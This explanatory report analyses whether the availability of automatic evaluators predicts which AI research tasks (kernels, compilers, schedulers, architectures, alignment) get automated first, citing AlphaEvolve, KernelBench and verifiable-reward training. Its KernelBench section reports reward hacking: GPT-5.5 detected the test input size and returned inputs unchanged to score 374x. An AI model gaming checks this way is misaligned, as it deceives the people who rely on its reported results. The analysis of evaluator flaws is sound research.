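# Evaluator availability as a predictor of which AI research tasks automate first

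## The forecast and the terms it uses

Evaluator availability is how easily a machine can score the result of a task. The forecast is that AI systems will first take over the AI research tasks whose results a machine can score exactly and with few resources, such as writing low-level code for chips, tuning compilers and scheduling jobs in a data center. Later they will take over tasks whose results take many resources to measure, are noisy or depend on judgment. These include designing model architectures and training recipes, choosing training data and, probably last, alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The forecast does not include dates.

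An evaluator is any procedure that takes a proposed result and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. Evaluators differ in the resources they take to run and in how closely their scores track the real goal. An *exact evaluator* measures the goal itself, or something very close to it, such as whether a program gives the right output or how long it takes to run. A *proxy score* is a measurement that takes fewer resources and stands in for the real goal. For example, developers often estimate how good a large model will be by training a small one and measuring its loss, a number for how badly it predicts text. Where no exact evaluator exists, developers can also use a *learned judge*, a model that grades the work, usually against a written list of criteria, but makes mistakes of its own.

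### The tasks in the ranking

A kernel is a small, heavily used routine, such as a matrix multiplication, that runs on an accelerator chip, the kind of processor used to train and run AI models. A good kernel returns the same numbers as a slow, trusted version in less time, which anyone can check by running both.

maderix's *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?* describes machine-learning software as a stack with readable Python at the top and hand-written kernels at the bottom. A compiler, which sits a layer above the kernels, translates the Python into instructions for the chip. Tuning a compiler means choosing which transformations it applies and in what order. A good result is a program that runs faster and still computes the right thing, which engineers check by running and timing a set of test programs. This check is slightly unreliable, since a transformation can pass every test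 and still break a program outside the set.

A data center's scheduler decides which jobs run on which machines, and when. A good schedule leaves few chips idle and finishes urgent jobs on time. Operators can test a schedule by replaying an old week of jobs in a simulator and counting the idle chips and late urgent jobs, assuming next week will look similar.

The scores available for the remaining tasks are worse. A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, and its training recipe is the set of choices about how it learns, such as how large a step it takes after each batch of examples. A good design yields a more capable model for the same computing budget. The direct test is to train the model at full size, but that takes an enormous amount of hardware, so researchers train small models and hope that the design that does best at small scale also does best at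 large scale.

Choosing training data means deciding which documents, code and examples to include and in what proportions. A good selection makes the model better at whatever people later use it for. Researchers evaluate a selection by training a model on it and giving the model a wide range of tests. This takes one training run per selection and measures only what the tests cover.

Good alignment research produces a method that makes a model follow its developers' intentions, including in situations nobody tested. Checking whether a method does this is a large part of the research problem. Researchers can score a model's behavior in tests, but a model that behaves well only in tests gets the same score as one that behaves well everywhere.

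### Where the forecast comes from

The idea began as a general claim about reinforcement learning, the method of training a model by rewarding its successful attempts. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, pointed out that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes many attempts to solve and a moment to verify. Other tasks run the opposite way: anyone can invent a diet in a minute, and learning whether it is healthy takes years. From this he drew "verifier's law". The ease of training AI on a task, he wrote, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and whatever is "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". He named five properties that make a task verifiable in the relevant sense:

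- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- a machine can check many solutions at once;
- the check follows the true quality of the solution closely, with little noise;
- the check ranks solutions by degree, so that a slightly better one gets a slightly better score.

A kernel has all five properties. A new architecture is slow to evaluate at full size, and tests on small models are faster but somewhat less accurate. Alignment research has trouble with the first property, because people disagree about what a solution would look like. Wei says the properties matter because a neural network learns by taking many small corrective steps, and a fast, clean score allows more steps with more information in each.

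His evidence is weaker than his explanation. He observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to verify. But he also observes that benchmarks lacking the first four properties tend not to become popular. The record of solved benchmarks therefore contains hardly any hard-to-verify tasks, so it can't show that those tasks lag behind.

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar claim in *Verifiability*, which compares AI with ordinary computing. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of which jobs computers would take was whether someone could specify the work as explicit rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he argues, the best predictor is verifiability: "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation". The AI must be able to practice the task, which requires an environment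 that is *resettable* (a new attempt can start), *efficient* (many attempts are possible) and *rewardable* (an automatic process scores each attempt). For other tasks, developers must rely on imitation or on generalization, where skill learned on some tasks carries over to others.

Karpathy's list overlaps with Wei's but doesn't require the score to follow true quality closely, so a misleading proxy could satisfy all three of Karpathy's conditions. His list does explicitly require a fresh start for each attempt, which Wei leaves implicit. Timing a kernel meets this requirement, since a team can do it ten thousand times in an afternoon, but choosing a research direction doesn't, because the team can't go back and spend last year on a different one.

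Wei and Karpathy write about tasks in general, and neither ranks the tasks of AI research. Wei's examples include puzzles, websites and geometry, while Karpathy's subject is the job market. Karpathy came closest to ranking research tasks in March 2026, when he was promoting autoresearch, his system in which an AI agent keeps modifying code to improve a measured result. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that an "agent swarm" could take on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", including metrics with a stand-in that takes less compute, "such as training a smaller network". He urges researchers to take themselves out of the loop wherever objective metrics exist, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

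The full ranking from kernels down to alignment is therefore an inference from these general claims. It also assumes that research tasks differ in ease of automation mainly because they differ in how well a machine can score them. Karpathy's remark about smaller networks casts doubt on the middle of the ranking, because architecture and recipe work would move up close to kernels if small models are good enough stand-ins for large ones.

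*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives an economic version of the forecast. It assigns each task two costs, one for an AI to produce the output and one for a human to verify it. The verification cost rises sharply when feedback takes a long time to arrive. The model implies that firms still have an incentive to deploy agents on such tasks rather than leave them to humans, even though they can't afford to oversee the agents. If that is right, the lack of an evaluator may do more to make automation dangerous than to delay it.

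### Evaluators in training and evaluators in use

An evaluator can be used while solving a problem or earlier, while training a model, and the forecast differs between the two cases. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* describes both. In the first, the problem itself comes with an automatic check, like a coding task with its own tests. A computer can then search by proposing solutions, scoring them, keeping the best and proposing again. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs this way, is the standard example. In the second, the check exists only for related practice problems, as in competition mathematics, where only past problems have answer keys. Developers can train a model on the practice problems, rewarding it when an automatic check accepts its answer (verifiable-reward training), and then use it on new problems that nobody can check automatically.

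Kernels have an evaluator both while the model practices and when it is used. Most research decisions have none in use, so the forecast for them depends on how well skill transfers from checkable practice. If practice on mathematics and code also makes a model a good judge of which experiment to run, the later tasks in the ranking could be automated soon after the early ones, and the order would be less distinct. If the skill stays close to what the model practiced, the gaps between tasks stay wide. Neither verifier's law nor Karpathy's conditions settle how far the skill transfers.

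Kim also describes a middle case, in which a model is given only a plain description of what a program should do. The model can write its own tests and then search for code that passes them. These tests are a weak check because the model may have misread the description. They help most when a problem with a weak overall check divides into parts with strong checks. An alignment project has many such parts, including getting the code to run, loading the data and computing the statistics correctly. The ranking therefore fits small tasks better than whole research areas, and much alignment research could be automated early even if no one has found a way to score alignment itself.

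The supply of evaluators isn't fixed either. People can do work in advance to make a task checkable, and Wei gives the examples of answer keys and thorough test suites, which are made once and make every later check easy. AI can do part of that work too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares programs that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It tests the checkers that came with existing benchmarks against a more careful one that its researchers built. If the new checker is right, the old ones consistently passed more than 20% of failed attempts. The researchers also had an AI agent design a checker from a blank prompt, and it reached about 70% of the human expert's quality in 5% of the time.

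The experiment concerns web navigation, which is very different from designing architectures, but it bears on the forecast in two ways. First, an automatic check can be wrong a fifth of the time, which would put the task lower in the ranking than it first appears. Second, better AI may produce better evaluators, which would move tasks up the ranking during the forecast period.

### What "automated" means

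A forecast about which tasks AI automates first needs to define "automated." The most useful definition available comes from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress, and O*NET is a catalogue that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks. Epoch's researchers divided the work of a frontier AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task's automation level, now abbreviated AL, from 0 to 5.

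| Level | Name | Division of labor |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a human drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
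| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch's researchers call their own ratings "quite subjective". The top level, AL5, is also open to interpretation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the scale in September 2026 to rate its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company reserves AL5 for a system that finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution. That is a lot more than finishing an assigned task alone. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, finds it unclear what AL5 would look like, and expects humans to keep the work between tasks, which is hard to describe as a task. In his view, every item on a list like Epoch's could reach the top level while the research process as a whole still depended on people.

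The step from AL4 to AL5 matters most for the forecast. At AL4 a human evaluates the output by approving it, so a task with no automatic score can reach that level if the model is good enough at it. At AL5 something has to replace the human's approval. An exact evaluator can do that for a kernel, but nothing comparable exists yet for choosing a research direction. Evaluator availability should therefore predict which tasks reach AL5 better than it predicts which reach AL4.

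METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a measure of automation based on budget. Agents and human experts work on the same problem at increasing budgets. At present, agents do better at low budgets and humans do better at high ones, and the budget at which humans overtake agents measures the agents' progress. Once humans no longer overtake agents at any budget, anywhere in frontier AI research, the work counts as automated by many definitions. This measure compares the quality of results at a given budget, whereas Epoch's levels record who does the work. The two can therefore give different results. For example, a company may hand a task to agents at AL4 because they are cheap, though its best people would do it better.

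### What would count against the forecast

The clearest evidence against the forecast would be tasks automating in the reverse order, for example if choosing training data or writing up research conclusions reached AL4 across the industry while kernel work stayed at AL3. One such case might be luck, but several would mean that something other than evaluator availability determines the order.

A long stall in a task with an exact evaluator would also count against the forecast. In his July 2026 talk *Autoresearch for Kernels*, Tejas Bhakta rated agents good at picking sizes and tuning parameters but bad at novel ideas and unusual tricks. His formula for beating hand-tuned kernels lists "ideas" separately from the verifiable goal. If agents still lacked those ideas after several more generations of models, having an exact score would have proved to be only a small part of what kernel work requires.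 Verifier's law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so its defenders could excuse a stall by calling the task unsolvable, but if they did so after every stall, they would no longer be making a forecast.

A rival predictor is whether a task is mainly implementation. When Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* collected predictions in 2024, all the participants concentrated on software engineering, such as implementing and debugging experiments, and two singled out generating or selecting data as promising. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark for research skill, similarly separates implementation from "research taste", which means deciding which problems deserve work, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Its eight tasks range from curating training data to defending models against adversarial prompts, so each research area includes both kinds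 of work. Implementation usually comes with tests and taste usually doesn't, so the two predictors mostly agree. Only unusual tasks can distinguish them from each other and from a third candidate, the amount of training data. For example, a kernel for a brand-new chip has an exact score but few examples to learn from, while a memo summarizing an experiment has millions of examples but no exact score. If AI reliably masters the memo first, training data explains more than evaluators do.

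Some apparent confirmations of the forecast should count for little, because progress on tasks with evaluators is easier to see as well as easier to train for. Epoch AI warns against streetlighting, which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. The same problem affects the best inside evidence, METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index behind its estimate of faster progress covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. A fair test needs information that doesn't pass through an automatic score, such as work logs that record who made which decision, or grades from experts who don't know whether a human or an AI produced the results.

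The ranking must also be written down beforehand. People and AI systems keep building new evaluators, so someone who looks back at an automated task will usually find a score for it, and may credit that score with an advance that came before it. The evaluator has to exist, and someone has to have judged its quality, before the task reaches AL4 or AL5.

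## Searching for faster kernels, schedulers and compilers with an automatic score

In evolutionary program search, a language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the best become starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind worked toward this method for several years. AlphaTensor (2022) found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and AlphaDev (2023) found faster sorting routines. FunSearch (2023) added the language model, which rewrote one short function at a time. AlphaEvolve (May 2025) can rewrite files of several hundred lines.

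### The loop, step by step

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), a human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". The human supplies a complete program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers to maximize. The starting program can be as crude as functions that always return the same constant. The human can also add equations, papers or instructions as background. The system then repeats four steps.

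1. It proposes a change. It draws a parent program and a few other past programs from its database, puts them in a prompt with their scores, and asks a model for an edit, which consists of a block of code to find and a block to put in its place. Without scores, the prompt would hold a heap of old attempts and no hint about which of them worked.
2. It scores the result. It applies the edit and runs the evaluation function on the new program, starting with small or easy cases so that bad candidates drop out early. A second model can grade qualities that are hard to code, such as simplicity. Without this step, nothing separates a real improvement from a plausible mistake, and the mistakes pile up from round to round.
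3. It stores the program along with its results. The database keeps several separate populations and tries to preserve different approaches, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. Without scores, it can't tell which version of each approach to keep.
4. It selects parents for the next round, mostly strong programs with some unusual ones among them. Without scores, this choice is a lottery, and at the end of the run the user has thousands of programs and no way to pick one.

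Researchers disagree about how much this machinery matters. When Novikov and colleagues switched off the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, results on two mathematical problems got clearly worse. But Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. One method, which repeatedly asked a model for a fresh program, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other, which showed the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without crashing, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably for much less money. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that neither simple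 method consistently surpasses both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area, and reports better results with a simple method of its own.

Both of Gideoni's simple methods use the score only once, at the end, to pick the winner, and not to decide what the model sees next. So a search can omit scores from steps 1, 3 and 4, with some loss, but it still needs the evaluator.

The quality of the score matters too, because a search over many noisy scores tends to find lucky candidates. Gideoni and colleagues also searched for *scaffolds*, programs that combine several model calls to answer one question, and tested them on competition mathematics. The searches graded each scaffold on three passes through the problems and kept the highest scorers. When the researchers graded the winners again, ten times each, the winners' accuracy dropped, and they did worse than a simple human-designed majority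 vote.

### The arithmetic of search

If a team has a budget *B*, each evaluation costs *c*, and each candidate has a chance *p* of being an improvement, the team can afford *B/c* evaluations and should expect about *pB/c* improvements. The table uses invented numbers for two teams that each have $10,000 and the same one-in-a-thousand chance per candidate, but one tests kernels for a cent each and the other tests training recipes by running them.

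| | Kernel test | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per evaluation (*c*) | $0.01 | $5,000 |
| Evaluations for $10,000 (*B/c*) | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Expected improvements (*pB/c*) | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Spending per expected improvement (*c/p*) | $10 | $5,000,000 |

The recipe team has about a one in five hundred chance of finding anything. It could hire better researchers to raise *p*, but with two runs it can find at most two improvements.

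If a stronger model raised *p* to one in ten, though, each improvement to the recipe would cost $50,000, which a company that spends billions on training would gladly pay. A similar change has already happened at a smaller scale. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch used millions of model outputs per problem and needed evaluations that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of outputs, so its users can spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate. As models propose better candidates, a search can evaluate fewer of them and use more computing on each one, so search should become practical for more tasks.

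The formula also leaves out the cost of generating candidates. Gideoni and colleagues generated 25 to 40 candidates per dollar with ShinkaEvolve, or roughly three cents each. Adding three cents to the cost of the hypothetical kernel test cuts the expected improvements from 1,000 to 250, while adding it to the cost of the training run makes almost no difference.

A larger omission is that tests make mistakes. Suppose the kernel test wrongly accepts 1% of bad candidates. Out of a million candidates, it would accept about 1,000 real improvements and about 10,000 false ones. If the errors are random, the team can retest all 11,000 accepted candidates for $110 and remove nearly all of the false ones, whereas repeating a single training run costs another $5,000. But if a flaw in the test lets the same bad kernel pass every time, retesting doesn't help.

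Finally, *p* falls as a program approaches the best performance the hardware allows, which is a common reason searches stall.

### What AlphaEvolve did for Google

In May 2025 Google reported four improvements to its own computing systems. The figures come from Novikov and colleagues' white paper and Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

| Target | Evaluator | Baseline | Result | Who checked |
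|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to data-center machines | Simulator using past workloads | The rule then in production | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered | Google, on newer workloads and then across all its data centers |
| Matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | Running time on Google's own chips (TPUs) | Rule written by experts | 23% faster on average | Google, on input sizes that the search had not used |
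| FlashAttention kernel on GPUs | Running time | Highly optimized compiler output | 32% faster (white paper); "up to" 32.5% (announcement) | Automatic comparison on random inputs, then human experts |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Chip area and power, plus a correctness check | Highly optimized human design | Unnecessary bits removed | Google's chip designers |

The scheduling problem arises because a machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a rule, a few lines long, that computes a priority from a job's needs and a machine's free processor time and memory. Google's scheduler considers only machines that can run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't put a job where it wouldn't run. Similarly, AlphaEvolve could change how the Gemini kernel divides a large matrix into tiles, but not the multiplication itself. In both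 cases, people had restricted the search so that correctness was guaranteed and only speed or capacity had to be measured.

FlashAttention, a fast way to compute a central operation in language models, offered no such guarantee. The search edited the compiler's output directly, so any edit could have introduced an error. The system compared each version with the original on random inputs, but Google still had human experts confirm that the final version was correct for all inputs.

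The circuit is the weakest of the four results. Novikov and colleagues say that synthesis tools, which later turn such a design into a layout of logic gates, independently found the same saving. AlphaEvolve found it earlier, which is convenient for engineers but may not have changed the finished chip.

All of these figures are Google's own, and outsiders can't rerun Google's scheduler or its Gemini kernel. The 0.7% is the most credible because Google measured it after deployment, on real jobs. The 23% also comes from a fair test, with half of the input sizes held back, and Google says the faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The claims about saved labor are looser. For the same kernel work, the white paper says AlphaEvolve's days of experiments replaced several months of engineering, while the announcement says they replaced weeks.

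A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gave a longer list of results. It reports a 20% reduction in write amplification in Spanner, Google's distributed database. Write amplification is how much data the database writes to storage relative to how much users asked it to write. The paper also reports insights for compiler strategies that made software nearly 9% smaller, and better cache-management rules, found in two days instead of months. These are also the company's own figures, and they have less support than the 2025 ones because Google DeepMind gives no evaluator, baseline or outside check for any of them.

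### One compiler decision, two scores

The 9% probably comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), a January 2026 paper by researchers at Google and Cornell, several of whom appear in Google DeepMind's acknowledgments. They used AlphaEvolve to rewrite rules inside LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. Their main target was *inlining*, in which the compiler replaces a function call with the function's body. Inlining can make a program faster or slower, larger or smaller, and finding the best set of calls to inline is intractable for large programs, so compilers rely on rules of thumb.

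The team ran the search twice, with different scores. In one search the score was the compiled size of a large internal program, which doesn't vary between measurements. Starting from a rule that never inlined anything, the search took a day and a half to produce a rule that made the program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. The search was faster when the language model wrote only the logic and a separate tuning program chose the numbers in it. It passed a 5% reduction in about five hours, and the share of candidates that didn't work fell from over 65% to 13%.

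In the other search, the score was the speed of the compiled program. Measuring speed means running a large program and timing it, which is slower and noisier than reading a file size. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search got stuck at a rule 2.4% worse than LLVM's. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, starting from scratch, hadn't beaten LLVM after about a week. The team succeeded only by starting Gemini 3 Pro from the older model's best rule, and the gain was 0.61%.

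This comparison is the closest that published work on compilers comes to a controlled test of the forecast. The tool, the compiler and the decision were the same, and the search did far better with the quick, exact score than with the slow, noisy one. But LLVM's developers may simply have left more room to improve size than speed, which would confound the comparison. Chen and colleagues do name the burden of compiling and evaluating each candidate as a constraint on the method, especially when the goal is speed.

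Their other results were mixed. For register allocation, which decides which values the processor keeps in its fastest storage, the search fell 0.15% short of LLVM's human-written rules, which the paper counts as a match. In XLA, the compiler that Google uses for machine learning, a new rule for choosing among equivalent versions of a program beat the manual ones by 7%. After a week of search, a rule for splitting a model across chips did about as well as the top entries in a public contest. Both XLA scores are estimates, not measured running times.

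The size result also looks smaller next to Google's existing system. Across more than ten production programs, the new inlining rule cut size by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for a neural network that Google had trained about two years earlier using older methods. The search therefore gained about a quarter of a percentage point, although the new rule is 143 lines of readable code and needs no neural network inside the compiler.

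### Anthropic's test of training code

Anthropic runs a fixed test each time it releases a model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. This is the same kind of search as one that keeps a database of competing programs, except that a single agent builds on its own earlier attempts.

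Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that the result doesn't measure a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because the task stayed the same, and the improvement over eleven months was very large. The human comparison is harder to interpret because Anthropic gives no figure for what a person would reach in a week, and someone who reaches 4x in an afternoon might get much further by then. Anthropic also chose the test and reported the results, so there is no outside check.

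### Outside tests of kernel writing

Researchers outside Google and Anthropic have tested kernel writing mostly with *KernelBench* (2025), a set of 250 problems. In each one, a model gets PyTorch code and must write a GPU kernel to replace it. The benchmark compares the outputs of the two versions and then times them. *KernelBench* is almost an ideal exact evaluator by the definitions used so far, and the reported results looked good.

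*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Stanford, 2026) later found two faults in the evaluator. The benchmark ran PyTorch without a hardware mode that speeds up matrix multiplication and can be switched on with one line of code, so an ordinary kernel that used the mode appeared to beat PyTorch. The test inputs were also all positive numbers between 0 and 1, which GPT-5.5 exploited by reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task. Its kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, recognized the size of the test input and returned the numbers unchanged, for a score of 374 times PyTorch's speed.

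The researchers switched on the hardware mode and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88, and none of the seven leading models they tested was faster than PyTorch on average. Most of that drop came from the fairer baseline, with a smaller part from catching cheats.

That average understates how useful the kernels are to someone who can time them, because that person would keep PyTorch's version wherever it was faster. After the corrections, the best of GPT-5.5's five attempts still beat PyTorch on 52% of the single-operation problems, 65% of the problems that chain several operations and 32% of those that involve a whole model. The models also had to answer in one turn, without seeing any timings, so the study measured the quality of their proposals more than how well search works.

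*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026), a small preprint from September 2026, found more flaws in the check. The benchmark tolerates a fixed amount of error, whatever the size of the right answer. On 4 of the 60 problems examined, the right answers were so small that a block of zeros passed. One kernel scored as 283 times as fast as PyTorch had written only 0.3% of its output. The model hadn't been trained to beat this test, so a search that rewarded high scores would presumably find such flaws more often.

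With stricter checks, GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the 56 remaining problems. On 22 of them, its kernel was faster than PyTorch, with a typical speedup of 1.235 times. The best open-weights model tested got 30.4% right under the same conditions. An evaluator makes it possible to search for solutions automatically, but the model still has to be able to propose good ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also report two searches that gained little or nothing despite a reliable timer. They tried 12 tiling configurations on each of 9 kernels and gained about 1% overall, because the original choice was already within 2% of the best on seven of them. They also asked a model to improve 11 working kernels over two rounds and gained nothing. One of those kernels ran 67 times slower than the baseline, and the model returned it unchanged. Google gained 23% by searching over tilings, so the gain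 from this approach depends on how much room for improvement the baseline leaves. That probably also explains much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's 52x, since specialists have worked on PyTorch's libraries for many years.

Even a real speedup may matter little if the operation is a small part of the whole job. In the large language models that Agarwal and colleagues profiled, most of the running time goes to a few matrix and attention routines that experts have already optimized. They estimate that kernels like GPT-5.6's would cut total running time by 1.3% to 2.5%. For a recommender system, which picks products or videos for users, they estimate 6% to 9%.

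Kernels can have a good evaluator, but someone has to build it. Agarwal and colleagues made ten measurement errors along the way, two of which hid real successes. Flawed evaluators can be repaired. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested kernels on many varied inputs against a high-precision reference, which caught all nine planted bugs and wrongly rejected none of the 15 correct kernels. While a kernel's timing is an exact score, a correctness check on a handful of inputs is a proxy, though a much better one than researchers have for most other tasks.

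### Schedulers that win on the test set

The choice of tests matters even more for schedulers, because their performance depends on which jobs arrive. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried three open-source search tools on ten research problems in computer systems performance. Each search ran for 100 rounds, took eight hours or less and cost at most $30. One search found a method for spreading the parts of a language model across GPUs that balanced the load as well as a proprietary method and ran 13 times faster. Another placed models on GPUs 20.9% more economically than the published solution. The tools found no improvement on one problem, reducing the cost of moving data between cloud providers.

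Cheng and colleagues warn that solutions "are only as strong as their evaluators", and later work supports this. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for valid inputs on which an AI-written program does worse than the human-written program it replaces. They found 49 distinct weaknesses in 30 AI-written programs for five problems, including the two GPU problems above. In 25 cases the new program ran much slower than the original on some input, and in 11 it used much more memory. Seven cases were crashes or invalid results, and in six the new program produced a worse solution.

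The program for placing models on GPUs shows how this happens. The human version was 45 lines long and made one pass through the models, putting each on the least loaded GPU. One of the AI versions was 456 lines long. It tried many orderings and swaps and scored better on the test workloads, but it got much slower as the number of GPUs grew. In a real cluster, which has to respond quickly when demand shifts, that delay could outweigh the benefit of better placement. The score didn't include the scheduler's own running time, so the search didn't penalize slow schedulers.

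Zhou and colleagues define a weakness loosely, since almost any rule will lose to some other rule on some input, and their hardest inputs might never occur in practice. Their follow-up gives stronger evidence, because they fed the weaknesses back into the search and penalized programs that had them. The final programs avoided the weaknesses but beat the human versions by less. In some cases the best robust program performed close to the human one, so part of the original gain had come from fitting the test.

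Google's scheduling rule did better in this respect. It was short, the team tested it on workloads that weren't used in the search, and the 0.7% was measured on real machines.

### What people supplied, and which cases they published

In every case above, a person chose the target and wrote or adopted the evaluator. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists two things that a customer must bring, a starting program and an evaluator. It quotes a director at the software company JetBrains as saying that engineers there "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". This puts a single optimization task at about AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, but it is little evidence of who runs the larger project. Cheng and colleagues surveyed more than 30 researchers in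 their field, who spend roughly 40% of their time designing and evaluating solutions, the stages that these tools take over. They spend the other 60% choosing problems, building the tests and writing up the results.

The way people state a problem and the hints they give can matter more than the search, though published gains are usually attributed entirely to the system. One of the nine problems that Gideoni and colleagues studied concerns a bound in mathematical analysis, where lower is better. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods all lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. The restatement lowered the bound by about twenty times as much as the search had. On the problem of packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached the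 best known result in all three runs when the prompt was full of expert advice, but in only one of three when the prompt just described the problem.

The published cases also come from people who had reason to show successes. Every customer that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote is pleased. Novikov and colleagues report that on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. But for Google's computing systems they describe four projects, all successful, and don't mention how many others they tried. The 0.7% and the 23% therefore show what a search can find when it works, but not how often a search on a new kernel or scheduler is worth running.

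AlphaEvolve's record has the same gap as the record of solved benchmarks, because Novikov and colleagues limited the system's scope to work that doesn't need manual experiments.

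## Training models on answers that can be checked

Verifiable-reward training uses automatic checks to change the language model itself, so that it does better on problems it hasn't seen. A search like AlphaEvolve uses the same kind of check but leaves the model unchanged, so finishing one kernel doesn't make the model better at writing the next.

### One training step

The developer needs a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with an answer key or programming tasks with tests. In each training step the model makes several attempts at a problem, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make the attempts that passed more likely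 and those that failed less likely. It repeats this over thousands of problems.

The adjustment follows a rule called a policy gradient:

θ ← θ + α · (1/*n*) · Σᵢ (*rᵢ* − *b*) · ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*)

- θ stands for the model's weights, and the arrow means that the expression on the right replaces them.
- α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
- *n* is the number of attempts, and Σᵢ adds up the terms for all of them.
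- *x* is the problem, and *yᵢ* is the model's *i*-th attempt at it.
- *rᵢ* is the reward for that attempt, 1 or 0.
- *b* is a baseline, here the average reward of the *n* attempts.
- π(*yᵢ* | *x*) is the probability that the model, with its current weights, responds to *x* with *yᵢ*.
- ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*) is the direction in which a change to the weights raises the logarithm of that probability fastest.

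Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass, so the average reward is 0.25. Each passing attempt gets a multiplier of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which makes the model more likely to repeat it, and each failing attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, which makes the model less likely to repeat it. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will have at least one success in only about 8% of its groups of eight attempts, compared with 90% for a model that solves it 25% of the time. A useful set of problems therefore has to include many that the model can already solve some of the time.

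Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, trained a model with about 4 billion weights on 5,000 competition mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem once per pass through the set, and they used a second network's prediction of the reward as the baseline. They also limited the useful change in any word fragment's probability to about 20% per update. The model made about 61,000 attempts over 60 updates, and the run took 2.6 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. At one minute per attempt, a person would have needed about 1,000 hours to grade all the training attempts.

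The check in that run compared only the final answer with the answer key, so an attempt that reached the right number through faulty reasoning got the same reward as a sound one.

### What training adds to search

Wei describes AlphaEvolve's search as "overfitting" to a single problem, which is harmless when that is the only problem anyone wants solved. Overfitting is a failure in training because the developer already has the answers to the practice problems and wants a model that can solve others. Kim points out that both methods are searches, AlphaEvolve through possible solutions and training through possible models.

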